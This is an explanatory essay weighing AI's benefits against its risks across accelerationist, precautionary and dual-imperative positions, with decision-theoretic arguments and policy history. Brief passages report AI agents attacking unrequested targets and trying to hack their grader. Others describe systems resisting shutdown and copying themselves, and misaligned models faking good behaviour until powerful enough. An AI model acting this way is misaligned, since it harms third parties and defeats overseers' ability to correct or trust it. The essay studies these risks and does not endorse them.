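# Weighing AI's benefits against its risks: accelerationist, precautionary and dual-imperative positions

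## The question and the three main answers

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cure diseases, speed economic growth and save millions of lives. It may also cause catastrophes as severe as human extinction. The debate is about how fast companies and governments should build it, given both possibilities. Many people on each side partly accept the other side's main point. They disagree about how much would be lost by waiting a year and how much danger the wait would remove.

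AI at the end of 2026 is already very capable. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI also does a growing share of the work of building its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave this as the main reason progress had become drastically faster since the summer.

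### Basic concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. The calls for a halt concern frontier models and their successors, not software that reads X-rays.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many authors also discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across most intellectual work. These definitions are vague, and some writers prefer their own. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

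Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It failed in 2026 in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned.

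An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, with less and less human work. A model writes the code and runs the experiments that produce its successor, and the successor does the same job faster. This could bring AI's benefits much sooner, but the systems could also improve too quickly for the people who study and control them to keep up.

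The usual way to compare gambles is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year and that 8 billion people are alive. Delaying it by a year would then mean 10 million more deaths. If safety work during that year cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives in expectation, so waiting would be better. The break-even reduction is 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. This calculation is crude, since it counts all deaths equally regardless of age and ignores everyone not yet born. A large enough change in any input would reverse the answer, and most of the debate is about the inputs.

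The answer depends partly on who counts. On the person-affecting view, a policy should be judged by how it affects people who exist now or will exist regardless of the policy. An eighty-year-old who will die before a delayed cure arrives has a strong complaint against the delay, while someone who would be born in 2300 only if humanity survives has no claim. On the impersonal view, that possible person counts too, as does everyone who might live in later centuries, so a very small cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh a great many deaths today. Extinction is terrible on both views because it kills everyone now alive, but it is far worse on the impersonal view.

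### Three positions and three questions

Accelerationists hold that the world should develop AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than now, because delay does more harm than it prevents. Supporters of the precautionary position hold that nobody should build the most advanced AI until its makers have shown it to be safe, even if the benefits come later. People who hold the dual-imperative position think that society has a duty both to obtain AI's benefits and to control its dangers. "Dual imperative" is a descriptive label that few of them use themselves.

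The positions give different answers to the same three questions.

| Position | What to do when unsure | Who bears the burden of proof | What a year of delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Keep building | Those who want to restrict AI | The lives and progress that AI would have brought |
| Precautionary | Hold off | Those who want to build | Benefits that arrive later, a price worth paying for survival |
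| Dual-imperative | Build only as fast as safety work can follow | Developers for the safety of their models, governments for heavy restrictions | A real loss, which good use of the year can justify |

The accelerationist default rests largely on history. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technological development, and names the precautionary principle as an enemy that would have prevented virtually all progress since the taming of fire. Max More had argued similarly in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) that a world that had always applied precaution would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. More's case depends on people being able to learn by acting, noticing harm and repairing it.

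The other side denies this for superintelligence, because people could not learn from a mistake that caused their extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that limits should be conservative and that development has to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because researchers cannot reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. The disagreement about defaults therefore depends on whether people could recover from the first serious mistake.

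More's own rules do not settle this. He puts known and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, which favors building. But he also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and allows restrictions where a harm is both severe and significantly probable. A reader who put the chance of extinction at 10% could accept most of the principle and still want a ban.

According to More, the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a restriction. The Wingspread Declaration of the late 1990s, which More attacks, places it on whoever proposes the activity. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement that applies the Wingspread answer to AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. It also requires strong public support, so a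 safety proof that convinced every expert would not be enough to lift the prohibition.

The precautionary position on AI is stricter than what lawyers usually mean by the precautionary principle. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and reported that most experts do not think it requires bans or a reversed burden of proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version is only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone can accept that version and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. General criticisms of the precautionary principle therefore often don't address the argument of people who want to stop AI, which is about one technology with an unusually bad worst case.

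Amodei divides the burden between AI companies and governments. In the September essay, he proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and confirm that the company has taken adequate time to make its models safe. In the January essay, he argues that government rules should impose the least burden needed to achieve their purpose, and that governments should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before taking much stronger action.

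The language is most heated on the harm that a year's delay would do. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the preventable deaths a form of murder. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. This reply has some force, but it assumes that medicine can get what it needs without the most advanced models, which is disputed.

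A paper on the opposing side gives a good summary of a calmer argument for speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that if aligned AGI would bring very large benefits, it is better, other things being equal, to have them earlier. It also grants that progress in alignment may depend on having more capable models to study. If so, a delay improves safety less than it seems to, because researchers spend it working on models that aren't capable enough.

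Defenders of precaution can accept that delay has drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as reason enough to act, but it also tells world leaders to weigh risks against benefits for pauses of different lengths. For Amodei, whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. A pause in 2023 made little sense on this view, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much about the dangers from them. People can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

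Plenty of people straddle these lines. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence and also expects AI tools to help human flourishing, so its statement is precautionary about one kind of AI and friendly to the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and for many assumptions recommends moving fast at first and slowly at the end: "swift to harbor, slow to berth." That is accelerationist for most of the voyage. And Amodei asks for a slower frontier while running a company that builds it, which supporters of a ban may well see as acceleration with better manners. (Amodei's company and Andreessen's investment firm both have money at stake in the answer.)

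### Pace, regulation and optimism

Views about the pace of AI development are separate from views about regulation, though the two are easy to confuse. Amodei pressed for regulation in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, but later said that slowing down made little sense at the time. Someone can want safety tests, reporting duties or rules against discrimination without wanting the next model to arrive later. More, who wants people to be free to innovate, still praises the common law for making people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to the risk they could foresee. That liability legally constrains developers without requiring them to slow down. A company can also slow down without a law requiring it to.

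How fast people want AI to develop is also separate from how optimistic they are about it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. Great expected benefits can even be a reason for care, since extinction would forfeit them all. Conversely, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that a pessimist can favor speed. In a commentary on the paper, the mathematician Haggstrom notes that some of its scenarios favor an immediate launch even when the chance of doom is as high as 95%. This result comes from counting only people alive today, most of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. In a note to the paper, Bostrom says that he leaves the impersonal view for future work, and that an all-things-considered answer would need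 other factors too.

So the word "doomer", which accelerationists use for their opponents, is a poor guide to what someone wants done. It describes a forecast.

### Other ways to sort the camps

In *The Stories We Govern By*, presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Ninell Oldenburg and Papyshev sort the camps by the risks each one sees rather than by pace. They distinguish people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars, who study present harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and the exploitation of workers. They analyzed one text for each camp: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalized communities. They compared the texts' visions of the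 future, social values, and views on the role of science and on how much power people have to change course.

The camps differ on the first three points. MIRI puts survival first and wants an international "off switch". Andreessen trusts markets and the people who build things. DAIR wants the affected communities to decide, and considers refusing to build a legitimate choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the camps agree on the last point, since each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They propose governing by observed results instead, with pilot programs, incident registers and rules that change as evidence comes in.

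The charge of determinism seems overstated, at least against MIRI. Its warning that disaster will follow unless governments act makes sense only if they can still choose to act. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that learning from incidents has a limit. Nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but an AI catastrophe may leave no second chance. They leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. They also call their study a snapshot, and it can't be more than that because it uses only one text for each camp.

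The way they sort thinkers hides disagreements about speed. They list Bostrom among the thinkers on existential risk because of his 2014 book, but in his 2026 paper he often favors moving quickly. None of their categories fits a position like Amodei's. They also use a manifesto written to rally supporters to represent every argument for going faster, including the careful ones.

Sorting the positions by pace makes the date of superintelligence the main issue, but critical scholars care more about who controls AI and who is harmed by it now. Some of them reject the whole trade-off. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in late 2023, the magazine Prospect described a contest between doomers and accelerationists. But it followed the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in treating both as products of one family of ideas about transcending human limits. Debates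 about speed also tend to leave out the possibility that AI will disappoint. *Humanity's Gambit*, an essay comparing the rival narratives, lists that outcome alongside rescue and extinction. If AI did disappoint, a year of delay would cause few deaths and prevent few, and the main loss would be the attention and resources that other problems had needed.

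## The accelerationist case

Accelerationists agree that AI should arrive sooner, but for different reasons. Venture capitalists cite cures and growth, an online movement appeals to thermodynamics, some researchers think the danger is real but worth accepting, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China. These arguments are logically independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

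### Lives lost to delay

The best-known argument is that AI will save lives, so slowing it will cost lives. Andreessen made it in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his investment firm a16z published in June 2023, and again in his manifesto four months later. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will prevent many deaths that would otherwise happen.
2. Slowing AI postpones the date when it starts to prevent them.
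3. So people who slow AI are responsible for the deaths in between.

Andreessen supports premise 1 by arguing that smarter people do better in almost every part of life and that human intelligence produced all existing science and medicine. AI adds to that intelligence, he argues, so it should improve the same things. He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He gives no figures, but the premise is plausible and few of his opponents deny it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, comes close to denying it, since according to Fortune she sees no positive use for generative AI.

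Premise 2 is weaker. Software that prevents car crashes doesn't need superintelligence, so a government could slow frontier models without delaying that software. The conclusion also assumes that failing to save someone is morally the same as killing them. Andreessen calls the preventable deaths murder, but most people distinguish the two. If he rejects that distinction, he also has to count deaths caused by developing AI too quickly as murder.

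The larger gap in the argument is that the cures arrive only if nothing goes badly wrong first. With the invented numbers used earlier, a year's delay saves lives overall if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Andreessen therefore needs a separate reason to think that waiting would reduce the danger little or not at all.

In his a16z essay, Marc Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Evolution has not given it a drive to survive, he says, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, and asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know the danger was near.

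The point about evolution misses what most safety researchers fear, which is that training will leave a system pursuing something its developers did not intend. A system can do that without being alive. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident were mathematics and code too, and they attacked targets nobody had asked them to. The attacks were far from causing extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that software simply stays under its owners' control. Andreessen's demand for testable claims is fairer. Researchers can now test whether models pursue unintended goals, though nobody can test the worst case.

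Some researchers accept a real chance of extinction but still favor speed, because they think people alive today would gain from having AI early. Bostrom's calculation is the most developed example. Others add that nobody can reliably predict how a delay now would affect the very distant future, so they give more weight to the clearer benefit to people now living, provided that developers also take adequate safety measures. This argument is better than Andreessen's because it accounts for the danger that waiting may remove, but it requires an estimate of that danger and a view about whose lives count.

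### Markets and the correction of mistakes

Every new technology brings mistakes, and Andreessen argues that many competing AI developers will find and fix them faster than a regulator would. He borrows his reasoning from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what works is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. On this view, prices reflect some of that knowledge, and when customers abandon bad products, sellers improve or go out of business.

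Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, give a more mathematical version. Both names are pseudonyms, and the notes are a founding text of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. They appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. A simple market shows how this works. Suppose firm i has market share x_i and grows at a fixed rate f_i, and the average growth rate, weighted by share, is f̄. Firms that grow faster than average gain share, so dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄). The average then rises at the rate

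df̄/dt = Σ x_i(f_i − f̄)²

which is the variance. If all firms are identical, selection has nothing to work with. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that heavy regulation slows progress by making everyone more alike. They add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below.

This argument is strong for ordinary harms. If one company sells an unreliable medical chatbot, hospitals can switch to another, whereas a regulator's mistake binds every company at once. But the theorem is about growth, and a product can grow because it is addictive or because its faults are hard to see. Selection also works by letting the unfit fail, which is tolerable when a failure ruins one firm but much less so when it could kill people who never bought the firm's product. Selection cannot improve how humanity as a whole handles AI,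 because it needs a population to select from and there is only one humanity.

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. But a company doesn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe either. Its owners can lose no more than everything they have, while the rest of the world could lose far more. Competition gives a company little reason to guard against losses that fall on others.

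Andreessen also distrusts the people who ask for regulation. In the a16z essay he divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules, as smugglers did from the prohibition of alcohol. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to restrain banks that were too big to fail. He says those banks are now much larger. The risk of such capture is a reason for governments to write AI rules carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger exists. Andreessen grants that motives don't settle the matter. He also ends the essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI engineers, so the same doubts about motive apply to him.

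### Effective accelerationism and physics

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic post by Turing Church, reports that Verdon's company, Extropic, has received $14.1 million to build AI hardware that exploits out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics. The e/acc philosophy starts from the same thermodynamics. It also draws partly on the philosopher Nick Land, who had earlier described capitalism as a form of intelligence.

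The argument begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with an outside source of energy can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and gives it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their view, life is good at this, intelligence helps life do it, and capitalism directs resources to whatever does it best. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post about the principle, places it at the core of the movement.

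The physics supports much less than this. The theorem behind the idea compares a process with the same process run backward:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse itself. The formula does not rank possible futures by how much civilization they contain. A forest fire, for example, turns free energy into heat much faster than a living forest does. The formula also does not determine how fast change must happen. Ten years is negligible on the timescale of stars, so someone who accepted the whole theory could still wait ten years for safer AI.

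Even with better physics, the conclusion would not follow, because a claim about what the universe tends to do does not establish what anyone ought to do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out this gap in the eighteenth century. A commenter under the notes made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat someone's mother for cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients should feed younger living things. And if growth were inevitable, there would be little need for a movement to promote it.

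The argument becomes valid if its supporters add that more life and intelligence would be good. Jezos and bayeslord seem to believe this, and many people would agree. But the argument then depends on that value judgment rather than on the physics. The same value could also favor caution, since a catastrophe might end intelligent life on Earth.

Jezos and bayeslord reply that the successors need not be human. They write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. They also say there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They give no evidence for this beyond the general theory, and bacteria have been extremely successful without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious.

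This outlook is very different from Andreessen's argument about lives, which assumes that human deaths matter a great deal. The two camps are still friendly. Andreessen puts Jezos and bayeslord at the top of the manifesto's list of "patron saints", which also includes Land.

### What past caution cost

More's proactionary principle is the most careful statement of the case from history. It came out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to overcome human limits. Besides placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, More asks decision makers to estimate the opportunities lost by giving up a technology, to treat natural and man-made risks alike, to keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm, and to set a date for reviewing them. He objects mainly that supporters of precaution imagine the worst result of acting and assume that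 not acting is harmless. Richer countries tend to have healthier people, so a rule that holds back the economy can itself make people ill. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, also considers the harms of inaction, and adds that in a fast-changing environment they may become visible only over time.

Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He says that opponents of civilian reactors invented the precautionary principle to stop them, and calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He notes that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, which the country never built. More traces the principle to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and doesn't mention reactors.

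In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by supplying electricity that would otherwise have come from fossil fuels. More reactors would presumably have prevented more deaths, though it is hard to count how many. But along with caution, high construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity led American utilities to cancel plants.

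Slow drug approval is the other standard example. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer estimated that delays by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that the agency saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives by being stricter than foreign regulators. The article is old and appeared in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, and the wide range shows that the method is rough. It is still believable that officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, because patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified, while most of those who died waiting for a good one cannot.

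Thalidomide shows what that strictness can prevent. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and withheld approval. In response to the disaster, Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs work, and critics such as Gieringer blame that law for much of the later delay.

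The record contains errors of both too much and too little caution, and on balance it may well favor less caution about medicines and reactors. It is a weaker guide to superintelligence. Thalidomide was a terrible failure, but doctors recognized the harm, companies withdrew the drug and legislators changed the rules. Economists can estimate the cost of slow approval only because some countries moved faster than others and both groups survived to be compared. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake or compare the results of different policies.

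More's principle allows for this difference. More would discount a possible harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it, so extinction, which nobody can adapt to, would get no discount. His rule about review dates also fits a pause fairly well, since a government can lift a pause that turns out to be mistaken. He would still demand evidence that the danger is significantly probable, and many accelerationists think nobody has supplied it.

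### The US government's doctrine

In 2025 the US government adopted much of this case as policy. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that February that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also repeated the bootlegger argument that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favor of "permissionless innovation".

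Vance ended his speech by comparing AI to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison leaves out the danger that most worries supporters of precaution, which is that AI, unlike a sword, might act on its own. Vance did add that safety concerns would not all "go out the window".

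The AI Action Plan followed in July. Under the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), federal agencies are to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when they hand out AI funding. The plan also calls for faster permits for data centers, support for models that anyone can download, and a "try-first" culture in American industry. The overall reason, according to the official website's introduction, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, is that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

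That reason is about national power, and it could justify speed even if AI saved no lives. The plan also complicates the argument about lives, because it says AI's potential is now limited by slow adoption, especially in large organizations, rather than by the availability of models. It cites health care as a slow sector and lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk among the causes. If that is right, hospitals might save more lives by using existing models well than they would lose through a delay in releasing the next one, and some regulation could even speed adoption.

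The government has kept to this course. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration presented an accord with the industry the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

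### Safety without slowing down

Most accelerationists accept that AI brings some dangers. In the a16z essay, Andreessen rejects four common fears (extinction, harm to society from what AI says, mass unemployment and extreme inequality) but agrees with a fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already prohibit hacking, theft and making bioweapons, and using AI for defense. For example, cryptographic signatures could show which videos are genuine, and AI could help protect computer networks and detect biological attacks. He thinks a ban would fail because AI is "like air" and only a totalitarian world government could stop it from spreading.

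Defensive AI is a sensible idea, and many supporters of precaution also favor it. It works best where defenders can act on a warning quickly, as when a company patches its software, and less well where protection takes months to manufacture, as with vaccines. Criminal law deters people who fear prison, but it does little to stop someone who is willing to die in an attack and nothing to stop an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. The Action Plan proposes tighter export controls on advanced chips and ways to verify their location. Those measures make sense only if governments can control some of what frontier AI needs.

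The plan includes more safety measures than Vance's speech would suggest. It states that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes research on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), control and robustness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Federally funded research institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. AGORA's copy of the plan specifies that this requirement should be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises.

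These measures are serious, and several would fit in a precautionary program. The plan's stated reason for the interpretability research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake, so safety here is partly a means to faster adoption. Officials would learn about dangerous capabilities from the evaluations, but the plan does not require developers to wait for the results or hold back a model that does badly.

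## The precautionary case

Precautionary principles come from the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Proof has often come too late. By the time scientists had firmly linked asbestos to lung disease, for example, much of the damage was done. Versions of the principle differ greatly in what they require.

### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle, found in the Rio Declaration, only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction when damage could be serious or irreversible. The strong form forbids an action until it is shown to be safe. The Wingspread Declaration's burden of proof reflects the strong form, as does the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), under which activities should not go ahead until their possible harms are fully understood.

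*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, applies the weak form to human extinction. It treats the fears of many leading AI experts as enough to meet the Rio threshold, and their disagreement about how likely extinction is as no reason to wait. Small island states argued similarly in the climate negotiations of the 1990s. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991.

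The strong form has less legal support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to infer a reversed burden of proof from a precautionary approach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that the strong form lacks enough international backing. International law may therefore oblige governments to regulate AI, but it offers little support for a ban.

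The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that it forbids every option, including inaction, because every option creates some risk. A ban on advanced AI might leave diseases uncured, so strong precaution would forbid the ban as well as the AI. According to Sunstein, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They feel losses more than gains of the same size, so they give little weight to a cure that hasn't been found yet. They also tend to think of nature as kind, which makes leaving things alone feel safe.

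This objection defeats strong precaution as a general rule. It is much weaker against the case for banning a single technology, because supporters of a ban can compare the risks on both sides and argue that extinction is far worse than a delayed cure. Sunstein does not object to such comparisons, and thinks it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of disaster. But the case for a ban then rests on the comparison, and the precautionary principle adds little.

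### Gardiner's repair

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by limiting where it applies. His *A core precautionary principle* (2006) builds on maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist, maximin selects B because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot.

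The rule is often foolish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first, giving up 8 in the good case to gain 1 in the bad one. Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under conditions borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
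- The options that maximin rejects could end in an outcome nobody can accept.
- People care little for gains above what the safe option secures.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so people can't invoke just any disaster they can imagine. The misbehavior of real AI systems makes it harder to argue, as Andreessen would, that AI fails this test.

**Unknown probabilities.** Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that a rough range is sometimes enough. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a year's delay was worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the true reduction is between 0.5 and 5 points, delay is better throughout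 the range and maximin is unnecessary. If it is between 0 and 5 points, the calculation doesn't settle whether to delay, and a rule like Gardiner's becomes useful.

People can also give bad outcomes extra weight even when their probability estimates are reasonable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this attitude risk-avoidance and distinguishes it from pessimism about probabilities that nobody can determine precisely. A precautionary argument can therefore hold even if forecasters agree on how likely a bad outcome is.

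The precautionary case requires that the risky option could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and extinction plainly qualifies. The safe option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, and people disagree about whether a world without superintelligence does. It probably does for a healthy thirty-year-old, but for someone with a fatal disease the worst case is still death, as in Bostrom's comparison with surgery.

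**Little interest in further gains.** Accelerationists reject this condition outright, because the gains are their whole reason for hurrying. Gardiner (2004) had defended the rule for climate change, where the loss was small enough to care little about. Gardiner put the cost of stabilizing emissions at about 2% of world production, and quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that Americans would reach a doubled income in 2062 instead of 2060. By contrast, Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

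Defenders of precaution can reply that a delay forfeits only the difference between having AI's potential benefits now and having them later. For a pause of a few months, that difference is small for most people, though not for those who die in the meantime. A permanent ban gives up far more, so the same rule could support a short pause without supporting a permanent ban.

The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more strictly. On his reading, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who takes this view can agree that AI's benefits would be enormous and still refuse to take the risk. But the view is demanding, because most people accept small risks of death for ordinary conveniences. They don't usually put everyone else's life at risk, though.

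Past arguments of this kind also give reason for care. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, but Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date. Strict regulation of those crops might have deprived very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions even about the environment.

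A rule called minimax regret handles lost benefits better. It compares each choice with the best one available in the same circumstances, and selects the choice whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Suppose that building AI now is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, while waiting is worth 60 either way. The largest shortfall is 40 for waiting and 1,060 for building, so the rule favors waiting even though it counts the lost benefits in full. An old person who considered only their own life might use different numbers, since AI could add centuries to that life and extinction would take away only a few years.

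Sunstein has criticized the precautionary principle for two decades, but he accepts some precaution about AI. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He does not say that those measures should include a ban.

### Keeping the choice open

Extinction is permanent, while people can at least partly make up for a delay in developing AI. The case for precaution can rest on this difference without appealing to a general principle.

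*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* draws on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence to explain why people might fail to switch off a dangerous system. Whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reasons to resist being switched off, and it might copy itself to other computers beforehand. It could harm people without hating them, just as drivers kill insects with their windshields without hating them.

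Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Let p be the chance that superintelligence built now would cause extinction, L the loss if it did, and c the cost of a year's delay if it would have been safe. Let q be the chance that a year of work would reveal the danger and avert it, if the danger is real. Building now has an expected loss of pL. Waiting has an expected loss of (1 − p)c + p(1 − q)L. Waiting is better when

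pqL > (1 − p)c

With the earlier figures of 8 billion lives for L and 10 million for c, if p is 10%, a one-year delay is justified when it has more than about a 1.1% chance of averting the disaster. If p is 1%, the threshold is about 12%. The argument therefore works at quite modest probabilities, provided that the delay helps to reduce the risk. The same test applies a year later, and it supports further delay only if that would still help.

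The year may help less than its supporters hope. A misaligned system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, in which case studying weaker systems would reveal little. The choice may also disappear if another country builds the system first. Ending a restriction can also be dangerous. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, favor a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI, but warn against banning only its deployment. Research would continue, and when the ban ended, companies might suddenly release very capable systems that nobody had tested gradually in the real world.

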